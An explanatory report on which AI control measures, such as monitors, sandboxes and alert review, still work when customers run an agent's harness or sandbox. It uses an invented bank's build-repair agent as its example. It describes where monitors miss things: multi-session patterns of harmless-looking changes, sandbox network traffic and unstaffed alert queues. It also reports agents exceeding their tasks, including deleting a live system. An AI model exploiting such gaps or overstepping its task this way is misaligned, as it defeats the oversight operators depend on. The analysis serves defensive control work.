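# Which AI control protocols still work on infrastructure the developer does not run

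## What is AI control, and what changes when a customer runs the agent?

AI control is a branch of AI safety that aims to limit the harm an AI system can do even if nobody can trust its model. It differs from alignment, which is the attempt to train a model to have no harmful tendencies. People who work on control assume that this training may have failed without anyone noticing, and ask how much damage the model could then do. They mostly rely on programs and people outside the model to monitor its actions, restrict what it can access and correct its work before it takes effect.

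AI control matters most for agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools, over many steps, to finish a task. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, a person still has to act on it, whereas an agent with access to a company's servers can delete files directly. The damage need not be deliberate, and a control that keeps an untrustworthy model from deleting a live system also works on a model that would delete it by mistake. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, reports that in December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division was given a routine bug to fix but instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, and the service was down for 13 hours.

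The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats monitoring and control during use as a second line of defence, behind the safeguards built into a model during development. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) places control in the same position, after a system is deployed.

Researchers designed the main control tools for a setting in which the developer, the company that trained the model, also runs the agent on its own computers and has its own staff read the alerts. In commercial use, these roles are often split among several organisations. The customer, which uses the agent in its own business and which laws often call the deployer, may run much of the system itself. A cloud provider may serve the model. An integrator, a third company that builds or configures the agent for the customer, may have set up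 the system and left. Whether a control tool still works then depends on what the tool needs and which organisation can provide it.

### Monitoring, sandboxing and trusted editing

A monitor is an automated system that reads an agent's inputs, outputs or actions and flags suspicious ones. It can be as simple as a list of forbidden commands, but more often now it is a second AI model that reads the record of the agent's work and gives each action a suspicion score. If the score passes a threshold, the system alerts a person or holds the action back. A monitor must run before an action to prevent it; if it runs an hour later, it can only help someone clean up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several things a monitor can examine, including inputs and outputs, the model's written reasoning and its internal computations. Only the party that runs the model can access its internal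 computations. Monitoring has gaps even where the developer runs everything. Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported such gaps at OpenAI in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, written for the evaluation group METR in October 2026.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent's code can reach. It applies these limits without judging whether an action looks suspicious, as a monitor must. If the sandbox has no route to the payroll database, the agent's code cannot alter the payroll, whatever the reason for trying. The limits also restrict the useful work an agent can do, so somebody has to decide which files and networks to open, and each opening is also a route through which the agent could cause harm outside the sandbox.

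In trusted editing, a weaker but more trusted model corrects a stronger model's output before anyone uses it. A model is trusted if people have good reason to think it will not deliberately cause harm, often because it is too limited to plan any. If the stronger model writes forty lines of code and three look wrong, the weaker model rewrites only those three, and the corrected version runs. This lets work continue, whereas simply blocking the output would stop it. But the weaker model has to understand the code well enough to repair it. The correction also has to happen before the output is used, so whoever controls that step decides whether any editing takes place.

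### The parts of a deployed agent

An agent is made up of parts that can run in different places, and the companies that sell agents have been separating those parts further. Seven of them matter here.

- The model is a large set of trained parameters that turns text into more text. It cannot open a file. It can only output a request that some other program open one.
- The inference endpoint is the server that runs the model and answers requests from the harness.
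- The harness is the program that calls the model, passes its tool requests on and returns the results. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering article by the developer of the Claude models, describes it as a loop, because the cycle repeats until the task is finished.
- The sandbox is where the agent's commands and code run.
- Credentials are the passwords and access tokens that let the agent into other systems. In Anthropic's design they stay outside the sandbox, so that code the model has written cannot read them. For many tools a separate program looks up the right credential and makes the call on the agent's behalf.
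- Tools are the functions and services the agent can use, from editing a file or searching the web to querying a company's own databases.
- Logs are the records of what happened. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a session log that holds every model call, tool call and result. New entries go on the end and old ones stay as they are, so that an investigator can reconstruct a whole run afterwards.

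The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to supply the context again each time. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz*, an article for German IT professionals, notes that every model call therefore carries the conversation so far, including tool inputs and outputs. Whoever runs the inference endpoint receives a running transcript of the agent's work, even if they run nothing else.

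Each control also needs a particular place in this assembly. A monitor that reads text can sit at the endpoint, in the harness, or at a gateway, which is a customer-run checkpoint that the agent's model requests or tool calls must pass through. A sandbox restricts the agent only as far as the sandbox's operator has configured it to. Trusted editing has to sit between the endpoint and the tools, which in practice means in the harness or at a gateway. A company that runs all seven parts can put each control where it works best, but when the parts are split between companies, each company can install only the controls that fit the parts it holds.

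### Who runs each part

Developers now sell the split as a feature. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a service in which the company supplies the harness and a place to run it, as an alternative to buying access to the model and building the rest. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced that customers could move the sandbox onto their own infrastructure while the harness stayed with Anthropic. Since November, some customers have been able to run everything except the model. VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* reports that in April OpenAI added local execution to its toolkit for building agents, in response to similar demand.

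Cornelißen has charted who holds what in the different versions of Anthropic's service, and so has *Self-hosted Managed Agents* (Vonk, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the documentation. The table below extends the comparison to a model served by a third-party cloud and to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The "model" column shows who controls the parameters, and the "logs" column shows who holds the full record of the agent's session.

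| Arrangement | Model | Inference endpoint | Harness | Sandbox | Credentials | Tools | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All run by the developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer and customer | Developer |
| Customer-run sandbox | Developer | Developer | Developer | Customer | Developer or customer | Mostly customer | Developer |
| Customer-run harness and sandbox, hosted model | Developer | Developer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
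| Model served by a third-party cloud | Developer | Cloud provider | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Open-weight model run by the customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |

Real deployments are messier than this. A customer-run sandbox may be hosted by a specialist such as Cloudflare or Modal, which rents out isolated computers by the minute. A cloud company does not always operate the models it sells. Anthropic's overview, for example, lists a version on Google Cloud labelled "Anthropic managed". Where the table has "customer", an integrator or supplier may be doing the work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that operate across organisational boundaries, describes a growing trade in ready-made agents, sometimes with the supplier's engineers available to tailor them. Organisations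 can now buy an agent without the expertise to build one, which the framework warns raises new questions about supplier risk. Such a customer may officially run the harness but have nobody who can explain its settings.

A customer has good reasons to want to run the parts itself. Its files stay on its own infrastructure, its network rules and audit systems are already running, and its staff know far better than any developer what normal overnight activity on their servers looks like. The customer may well be the better operator for sandboxing in particular, since it knows which systems the agent should not access.

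But a customer that runs the service also takes over jobs that Anthropic used to do. Cornelißen lists securing the server, the database and the sandboxes, installing updates, and spotting unusual use. A developer looks for unusual use across many customers, with staff who know the model's habits. A customer starts with one agent and whatever time its security team has. Casper and colleagues conclude that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, and that no single one of them can ensure an agent is safe. That is true, but it also means each party can assume that another one is watching.

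### A bank's agent and one repair

The example used from here on is an invented bank that employs several hundred programmers. Whenever one of them changes code, an automated process called a build assembles and tests the program. Builds fail often, usually for mundane reasons. The bank has an agent that repairs failed builds by reading the error, finding the cause, changing the code and running the build again. It works day and night and takes 2,000 actions a day, or one every 43 seconds. Each repair takes about twenty actions, so the agent makes about a hundred repairs a day.

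The job is realistic. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) lists fixing broken builds among the work that agents now do unattended, and concludes that nobody can rely on a person to check every step. Anyone who can change the bank's code can also, a few steps later, change how the bank moves money.

For example, a build of the payments program might fail at 3:10 a.m. because an outside library it depends on has renamed a function. The bank's build server starts the agent and hands the error report to the harness, which sends it to the inference endpoint with the agent's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to open a file. The harness passes the request to the sandbox, where a program opens the file, and the harness returns the text to the model. The model then outputs a corrected line of code. The sandbox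 saves it and runs the tests, which all pass, and the harness returns the result to the model. Next, the model outputs a request to submit the change. A program outside the sandbox attaches the bank's credential, and the change goes into the repository, where the bank's code is stored. In the morning, the bank's release system deploys the repaired program.

The next table shows which companies could have seen each step. A company counts as seeing a step if the step passes through its machines in readable form, or if the company can fetch the record from a log. The table doesn't show whether the company keeps that information or looks at it, which depends largely on retention rules.

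| Step of the repair | All run by the developer | Bank runs the sandbox | Bank runs harness and sandbox | Third-party cloud serves the model | Bank runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed build starts the agent | Bank, developer | Bank, developer | Bank | Bank | Bank |
| Text goes to and from the model (error report, file, corrected line, test result) | Bank, developer | Bank, developer | Bank, developer | Bank, cloud provider | Bank |
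| Commands run in the sandbox | Developer | Bank | Bank | Bank | Bank |
| Change reaches the repository with the bank's credential | Bank, developer | Bank, perhaps developer | Bank | Bank | Bank |
| Repaired program goes into service | Bank | Bank | Bank | Bank | Bank |

When the agent runs tests in the sandbox, the model may receive only a line reporting success, even if the test program started forty processes, wrote to a temporary folder and downloaded a package from the internet. The sandbox operator can record all of this, while the endpoint operator receives only that line. A developer that hosts only the model therefore has an almost complete record of the agent's requests, reasoning and proposed code, but a limited, second-hand record of its actions.

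With a third-party cloud in between, the developer may see neither, depending on its terms with the cloud provider. With an open-weight model, only the bank sees anything. Casper and colleagues note that people can alter and use such models without any oversight, and the right-hand column of the table shows how little prevents this. Bollinger and colleagues find that investigators outside the company can also observe fewer traces as agents move from the cloud to mixed arrangements and then to fully local ones. They add that cloud providers and sellers of model access are the firms best placed to see agent traffic, but are not the ones now monitoring for AI safety risks.

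When the bank runs the harness and the sandbox, it sees everything listed in the table, which is more than the developer sees in any arrangement, so the bank is not necessarily worse off. But it lacks access to the model's internal computations and may not have an adequate monitor, so it may see a step without having a working control over it.

### When does a control survive?

A control still works after a change of operator if it gets the data it needs, is switched on, has someone who can act on its output, and can be checked from outside. Failing even one of these tests can make a control worthless.

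Of these, the table already covers only data. Suppose the developer runs an excellent monitor at the inference endpoint, and the bank runs the sandbox. The monitor is on, trained staff read its alerts, and auditors have inspected it. If the test program behind that single line of output starts sending the bank's source code to an unknown server, the monitor can't flag this because the connection never appears in the text. With the sandbox's network records, the same monitor might catch it within seconds.

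A control can also have all the data it could use and never run. Suppose the bank's sandbox software can restrict network access to a short list of approved addresses. During the first week, the restriction blocks a package that a build needs, so a programmer turns it off, and nobody turns it back on. Contracts and product descriptions cover what the software can do, but only its settings show whether the restriction is on. Evidence about actual configurations therefore counts for more than a list of features.

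Someone must also be able to act on the monitor's alerts. If it flags one action in a hundred, the bank's agent produces twenty alerts a day. If they are spread evenly around the clock, about thirteen arrive outside an eight-hour shift, including the one for our ten-past-three repair. If nobody at the bank is on duty at that hour, the monitor only keeps a record. Whoever responds also needs the authority to act. A developer that sees something alarming at the endpoint can stop the agent by refusing further requests, but it cannot withdraw the bank's credential or reverse a bad change in the bank's repository. The bank can do both, provided the alert reaches it and the person who reads it has permission to halt a system that the programmers depend on.

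Outside checking is the easiest test to forget, because a control can work perfectly without it. Suppose the bank's monitor gets the right data, runs all the time, and has staff on duty overnight. The bank's regulator, the developer, and customers with money in the payments system still have only the bank's word for this. If only the bank holds the logs and it can edit them, showing them to an auditor proves little. A control can also pass this test without working, as when an auditor with full access to the settings can prove that the monitor has been off since March. An outside check lets other people find out whether a control is in place, but it cannot repair one. When a single company trained the model and ran the agent, it was at least clear which company to ask.

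## What can the developer monitor when it does not hold the logs?

A developer that hosts only the model can still check the text of each request as it passes through the inference endpoint. It can review that text later, alongside text from other sessions, only if the customer lets it keep the text. Many large customers buy zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not keep prompts and responses after answering a request. In 2026, ZDR conflicted with developers' wish to monitor their strongest models more closely. Under the resulting compromise, the customer keeps the records, and the developer or a cloud company runs the monitor.

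### Why checking each request is not enough

Under zero data retention, models called classifiers check each request as it arrives and sort it into categories such as ordinary programming or preparation for a cyberattack. These checks can miss an attack that spans several interactions if each looks harmless, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. Anthropic's September threat report describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives a similar example from OpenAI, in which requests resemble ordinary research until someone reads them together.

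Each request from an agent includes the conversation so far, so the request for the twentieth action in a repair normally contains the previous nineteen actions. A classifier that reads only that request can therefore judge the whole repair, but it cannot compare that repair with the other ninety-nine the agent made that day.

Suppose the bank's agent switches off a failing security test on Monday, loosens a permission on Wednesday so that a build can fetch a file, and adds an outside library that uses the permission the following Tuesday. Each change gets its build working again, but together they give outside code a way into the payments program. A monitor needs all three sessions to connect the changes, out of about 900 the agent completed over those nine days.

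Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can detect behaviour over time only if it keeps some record over time. That record need not include the full text. Even under its older zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it could notice that one account had scored high for hacking forty times in a week. But a score only measures what the classifier was built to detect. If each of the agent's three changes scored close to zero, the scores would not reveal a problem even when combined, and nobody could check the text for something else because it would no longer exist.

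### The dispute over 30 days of data

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began to require data retention for its most capable models, the Mythos class, which includes the Claude Fable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets the period at 30 days on every platform that offers these models. Anthropic argued that espionage and extortion campaigns can be detected only by looking across many requests. In 30 days, our bank's agent would add 3,000 repairs to the stored data.

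Anthropic also limited access to the data, so by default none of its staff can read it. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it. A log records each access, and the reviewers cannot alter it. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

That did not satisfy regulated firms. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data breached privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The legal claim is doubtful when stated so broadly, since the GDPR lets a contractor store data under certain conditions. The objections in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* are more specific.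 A firm that lets an additional company hold its data has to notify its own customers and update contracts. Many firms also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and even a careful reviewer at Anthropic is not authorized to see them.

On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, a way to search for patterns across interactions without letting OpenAI staff see the content. OpenAI also said that some recent models had come with retention requirements that conflicted with customers' security obligations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) made the comparison with Anthropic explicit in its headline.

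Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers and with the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. The Stack noted that customers still had to store data that Anthropic's systems could monitor, but could now keep it in their own cloud accounts. The public beta opened on 23 November.

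In the meantime, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. So for about twelve weeks, some of the most heavily regulated firms could use these models without Anthropic storing the data it had called necessary in June. Anthropic evidently either considered the risk acceptable or was unwilling to lose the business.

### What the clouds keep

A bank that buys Claude through a cloud company needs to check which product it is buying, because that determines who processes its data. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic processes the data on its own service, Claude Platform on AWS, the "Anthropic managed" version on Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry. The cloud provider processes it on Amazon Bedrock and the "Google managed" version. So the bank can buy the same model from Amazon in two ways, and Anthropic handles the retained data in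 only one of them.

The table compares the three main cloud services in early December 2026. The Google column is for the version that Google manages.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Google's agent platform | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models under the special rules | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1; OpenAI's models, except open-weight ones | All Claude Fable and Mythos versions; OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | Claude Fable and Mythos |
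| What the provider keeps | All Fable traffic, but only flagged OpenAI traffic, for up to 30 days | All prompts and responses, for up to 30 days | Prompts and responses, for 30 days |
| Who may read it | Amazon staff, if a classifier flags Fable traffic | Authorised Google staff, if flagged | Probably Anthropic's approved reviewers, if flagged |
| Does the developer receive it? | No | Google and Anthropic give different answers for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, as data processor |
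| Who is exempt? | Customers eligible for EFS, until 31 December; approved ZDR customers for OpenAI's models | Projects with ZDR approved by the model's developer | Customers whom Anthropic has told they are eligible for ZDR |

On Bedrock, the searches run after the model has answered, so they cannot stop an action. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, stores and processes the retained data and shares none of it with the models' developers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Anthropic trained Fable and knows its behavior best, but on Bedrock it depends on AWS or the customer to report anything odd. AWS's rule names only Fable 5 and 5.1, while Anthropic's requirement also covers Fable 5.2 and applies wherever Anthropic offers the model.

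If AWS keeps only the traffic to and from OpenAI's models that a classifier has flagged, a later search can only connect requests that each looked suspicious on their own. The repair agent's three changes each looked harmless, so AWS would not have stored them.

Google Cloud has three sets of rules. The first covers Google's own ordinary models. Google logs prompts to these only when a classifier finds suspicious activity, and keeps them for up to 90 days. Customers with a Cloud Master Agreement, a contract that replaces Google's online terms, are exempt by default. A bank with several hundred programmers may well have one, and Google would then keep no prompt log of a repair agent running on an ordinary Gemini model. The second set covers what Google calls its frontier models, which so far include only a cybersecurity version of Gemini 4 Argon. Google may log prompts and responses for up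 to 30 days inside the customer's environment, but its staff are not allowed to read them if the customer has a master agreement.

The third set, for other companies' most advanced models, is the one in the table. Google says that customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must turn on sharing of the retained data with Anthropic, as Anthropic requires, but Anthropic says the data stay in Google's environment. Both could be right if Anthropic's tools run inside Google's systems, and Google does say that model providers use automated tools to analyse the logs. Or one company may not have updated its documentation. A bank should get written confirmation of whether Anthropic has access to the data, because that determines whether the developer can monitor the agent across sessions.

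In Foundry, customers set retention separately for each Azure subscription, and a customer with zero data retention (ZDR) has to open a second subscription to use the covered models. Pogorelec reported in late November that EFS had yet to arrive in Foundry.

Many agents fall outside all these special rules. Anthropic's requirement covers only its Fable and Mythos models. For its other models, Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except for flagged content and legal holds. Google applies its strict rules to recent Opus and Sonnet models only when a customer uses them within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. So if our bank runs its repair agent on an Opus model, the provider probably checks each request but never compares one repair with another. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps abuse-monitoring logs by default for up to 30 days on nearly all uses of its own service, and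 customers need its approval for an exemption.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Suppose the bank uses Fable through Anthropic's own service, with all the EFS options on, and the payments build fails again at 3:10 a.m. The harness sends the error report to Anthropic's endpoint, and the model answers. The prompt and response, which Anthropic calls "Sealed Safety Data", then go to storage in the bank's cloud account. The bank encrypts this store with its own keys, decides who has access and keeps the access log. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy.

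Next, automated systems analyse a rolling window of the stored traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. Anthropic runs this analysis on its own platform, AWS runs it on Bedrock, and Google runs it on the Google-managed version. No employee of any of these companies can read the conversations. The bank's keys protect the text from people at the provider but not from the provider's monitoring software, which has to read it. If the bank withdrew the key, the monitor presumably couldn't read the text either.

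When the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains neither prompts nor responses. The bank can collect it from its storage or through an API and add it to the system its security team already uses for alerts from other software. The team then opens the flagged transcripts, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*).

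A customer can set up the arrangement wrongly, because customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are three separate options. A bank that chose only the first would hold its own data but would not have ruled out review by Anthropic's staff. The arrangement also doesn't cover some features, including Anthropic's hosted code execution, its file storage and its connector to outside tools. Data that pass through these features follow other retention rules, and Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its service to block these features. A programmer who adds one of them to the harness may move part of the agent's record outside the arrangement without noticing.

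Who holds the logs also depends on who runs the harness. If the bank uses Claude Managed Agents with Anthropic running the harness, Anthropic stores the session transcripts until the customer deletes them, and its older form of ZDR is not available. If the bank hosts the service itself, the bank stores the transcripts. The title of this section therefore doesn't fit every enterprise agent, because some customers let the developer both run the harness and hold the logs.

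### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's system begins similarly. In the version that preserves ZDR, the bank must set up storage that it controls, and OpenAI's automated systems scan it for patterns across related interactions. If they find one, the bank receives a full alert and OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity.

OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the account, for example by cutting off access, but its staff still do not see the conversation. The bank can investigate with its own records and can choose to show OpenAI the relevant text if it wants to appeal.

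| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | ZDR with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | The customer's cloud storage | Storage the customer controls |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| Who runs the analysis | Anthropic, or AWS or Google on the versions they manage | OpenAI |
| What the customer receives | A Safety Case, to match with its own transcripts | The full alert |
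| What the developer receives | The customer's report after review | The alert's category and severity |
| Who reads flagged text | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares it |

Anthropic may learn more than the table lists. It runs the detection on its own platform, so it could presumably count the Safety Cases, but its announcement states only that the flags go directly to customers.

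OpenAI also reserves the right, in its developer documentation, to withdraw ZDR for particular models and customers after written notice, which would let it monitor more. One replacement is Private Retention, under which OpenAI stores encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages but excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. It may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests, so there is some chance that the sample will preserve evidence of a slow pattern of requests that look harmless individually. The stricter replacement, Safety Retention, is for cases where OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that classifiers have flagged. Because OpenAI must give notice first, either replacement covers only what the bank's agent does afterwards.

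The bank needs a way to check that the analysis runs as OpenAI describes, and OpenAI needs a way to check that the bank's storage is complete. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its documentation now refers to one for further details of Private Retention. Gogia considers the architecture entirely workable and verification the hard part. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, outlines one possible way to provide that verification. Tetali proposes confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read them. With remote attestation, the processor also signs a statement of which program it is running, and an outsider can check the signature. A bank could then confirm that only the agreed monitor had opened its transcripts, but not that the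 monitor was effective. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the open problems. Each update changes the program, so somebody has to inspect the new version before others can rely on the signature.

### Would these systems catch an agent acting against its user?

Both companies say their systems protect against badly behaved agents as well as people. Pogorelec mentions agents that go beyond their users' intentions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. OpenAI gives the example of a system that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. But most of the activities Anthropic says its monitor looks for are things that criminals do.

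Detecting an agent that misbehaves on its own initiative overlaps a good deal with detecting one that a person is misusing. An agent that breaks into a database leaves much the same transcript in either case, so a monitor can flag the break-in without determining who initiated it. If the repair agent found an administrator's password in an error report and began using it elsewhere, a search for misused credentials would have a fair chance of detecting it.

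Other harmful actions look like ordinary work. Engineers sometimes delete and rebuild a live system on purpose, so a rule against hacking would not catch the agent that did this at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025. That action was wrong because the task didn't call for it, and a monitor can detect this only if it is set up to compare the agent's actions with its instructions. The transcript makes this possible because it contains both the instructions and the agent's requests. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate for this kind of mismatch or for misuse by people.

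Alerting the customer works better when an agent is working against the customer than when the customer is misusing the agent. If a criminal runs the customer company, a Safety Case sent there warns the criminal. If a bank's agent is working against the bank, the bank is the victim and has every reason to want the warning, and it is also the party that can undo the change.

### What the transcript leaves out

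All these systems read transcripts, and a transcript is an incomplete record of both the model's thinking and the agent's actions.

Only the operator of the endpoint can examine the model's internal computations, and it also sees the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The customer sees only the reasoning that the endpoint returns. Pogorelec describes the material stored under EFS as AI inputs and outputs, so it is unclear how much of the reasoning is stored. A bank that wants its reviewers to see why the agent loosened a permission should check in advance how much is included.

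How much the developer can monitor of an agent's actions depends on who runs the tool. When Anthropic runs the agent's code in its own hosted environment, it has direct access to the machine and may retain data for up to 30 days. When the customer runs the tool, Anthropic sees what the harness sends back. With Anthropic's browser tool, for example, the customer's computer carries out the clicks, and Anthropic receives page content only as part of the requests to the model. An outside service that the agent calls may also keep a record, under its own rules.

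If the test program in the payments repair contacted an unknown server, the connection would not appear in Anthropic's 30-day store, the bank's Sealed Safety Data or anything OpenAI's software analysed. The companies spent much of 2026 arguing over who should keep the transcript, which does not contain this kind of evidence.

The bank has the sandbox's network records, which show the connection. If a Safety Case about the night's repairs arrives in the same system as those records, someone on the security team can look up what the sandbox was doing at 3:10 and find the connection within minutes. The provider's monitor cannot find it unless the bank also sends it the network records, and neither announcement provides for that.

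### Who answers the alert?

In the original setting, the developer's own staff read the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reported in September that under EFS, the customer owns the alert queue and has to staff it. Gogia made the same point about OpenAI's system, saying that under ZDR the work of investigating still has to be done, but by the customer.

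Customers may ignore the queue. Security teams already have more alerts than they can read, and the programmers who depend on the agent will not want it stopped. Anthropic replies that regulated customers asked for this because their own staff have the training and clearance to read the material. That is a good reason to let customers do the review, though it does not show that they will. A bank's reviewer can open a transcript containing confidential payment details the same night and will know whether the payments build normally fails at that hour, while an outsider would have to ask. Many of these firms would otherwise have gone without the covered models or used them under ZDR, and in either case there would have been no search across sessions.

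But clearance doesn't ensure that anyone is on duty at 3:10 a.m. The beta opened less than two weeks ago, too recently for evidence on how quickly customers respond. The change also weakens outside checking. Under the June rule, a log that reviewers could not alter recorded every time an Anthropic employee opened a conversation. Under EFS, the bank sets up its own access log, and if an analyst closes a Safety Case without reading anything, the developer has at most the bank's report to go by.

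Cloud providers have some leverage over their customers. AWS may email a customer about suspected violations and suspend its access if it does not answer, and Google can suspend a customer that fails to deal with a problem. These powers help only when the provider asks about a problem, and they are weaker than a contractual duty to investigate every alert.

OpenAI's design has a better backstop because severe alerts also go to OpenAI, which can refuse further requests even if nobody at the bank is awake. But OpenAI has to act on a label alone. If the label is wrong, the bank may lose its repair agent overnight, and to contest the decision it may have to hand over the text it used ZDR to protect. These drawbacks seem acceptable when the agent can change payment software, at least for alerts of the highest severity. Anthropic could get much of the benefit by recording whether a customer has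 opened each severe case, which would reveal nothing about the content.

A developer that gets some signal can also notice faults that no single customer would. Suppose a new version of a model starts trying to enter databases that its tasks don't require, once or twice a month at each of fifty banks. Each bank's security team blocks the attempts and treats them as an isolated oddity. OpenAI could see fifty customers reporting the same category in the same month and look for a fault in the model. Anthropic would depend on the banks' reports and whatever count it keeps of Safety Cases, and on Bedrock it would need AWS or the banks to contact it.

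## Does a sandbox still limit the agent when the customer runs it?

A sandbox blocks actions instead of reporting them, so it works even when nobody is on duty. It also doesn't need a transcript or the developer's knowledge of the model, so it generally loses less effectiveness than a monitor does when the customer takes over. But how much a sandbox limits the agent depends on its settings, which the developer can no longer see once a customer runs it.

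### What a sandbox has to restrict

The repair agent needs the code of the program it is fixing and a temporary folder for test results. It doesn't need the personnel files or the folder where a programmer keeps passwords, and the simplest protection is to leave those out of the sandbox. Access can also be partial. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a desktop agent, Claude Cowork, that can only read some folders and can write but not delete in others.

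Every program the agent starts should also run under a user account without administrator rights, and should be unable to see or stop other programs on the machine. Operators usually arrange this with a container, which gives a group of running programs their own view of files and the network, or with a virtual machine, which imitates a computer with its own operating system. A virtual machine takes longer to start but generally gives stronger isolation.

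Network limits are usually set by an allowlist, which names the only addresses that programs in the sandbox may contact. *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's suggestion that the allowlist for an agent that fixes broken builds might contain only the git host, which stores the code, and the package registry, which supplies outside libraries.

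Credentials let the agent change things outside the sandbox. If the sandbox holds a password for all the bank's code, a tight limit on local files does little to protect that code. VentureBeat reports that in most production deployments the agent holds its own access tokens, so an agent that misbehaves can use them.

None of these limits depends on what the model intends. By contrast, Anthropic's automatic permission check for Claude Code, its coding agent, has to judge each action, and it catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run. After an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude harmful instructions, Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and the network would have worked, because nothing about the request looked unusual. But these limits block only the routes that somebody thought to close, and Anthropic acknowledges that more capable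 models are better at finding others.

A sandbox also can't stop harm the agent does through a channel it is allowed to use. Suppose the agent's corrected line makes the payments program round some transfers the wrong way. Submitting changes is the agent's job, so the sandbox lets the change through, and in the morning the faulty program runs on the bank's live systems. Only a person or program that examines the code can catch the fault.

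### Why the harness sits outside the sandbox

In Anthropic's first design for Managed Agents, one container held the harness, the session log, the credentials and the code that the model wrote. Anthropic explains that an attacker only had to persuade the model to read its own environment, and could then use the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Tokens with fewer permissions would have helped, but Anthropic would have had to guess what increasingly capable models couldn't do with them. Instead, it moved the credentials, the harness and the log out of reach of the model's code.

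The log is outside the sandbox, so code in the sandbox can't rewrite the record of what it did. If the sandbox crashes, the harness treats the crash as a failed command and can start a new sandbox from a standard recipe.

Pogorelec points out that Anthropic promises to keep credentials out of the sandbox only for "supported API calls" and for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to other software. A bank whose agent also connects to other systems, such as an old ticketing system, should find out where their passwords are stored before deploying the agent.

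A harness outside the sandbox can weaken it if the harness can make exceptions. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox determines whether the sandbox applies to each command, and a tired user can approve running a command without it. Anthropic contrasts this with the first version of Cowork, in which no program could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved Cowork's harness outside the virtual machine because a failure at start-up had made the whole product unusable. The virtual machine still restricts the code the agent runs. An agent that works unattended at night should have no way to request an exception, since nobody is there to refuse it.

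### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic now offers Managed Agents in three forms, and the customer's control over the sandbox differs in each.

| | Hosted by Anthropic | Customer-run sandbox (May 2026) | Fully self-hosted (private beta, November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Anthropic | Anthropic | Customer |
| Sandbox | Anthropic | Customer, or a provider it hires | Customer |
| Credential store | Anthropic | Anthropic, except for credentials the customer puts in or around the sandbox | Customer |
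| Session history | Anthropic | Anthropic, with content also on the customer's machines | Customer |
| What leaves the customer's network | Everything the agent works on | Inputs and outputs of every tool call, and the agent's saved memory | Every model request, with the conversation so far |
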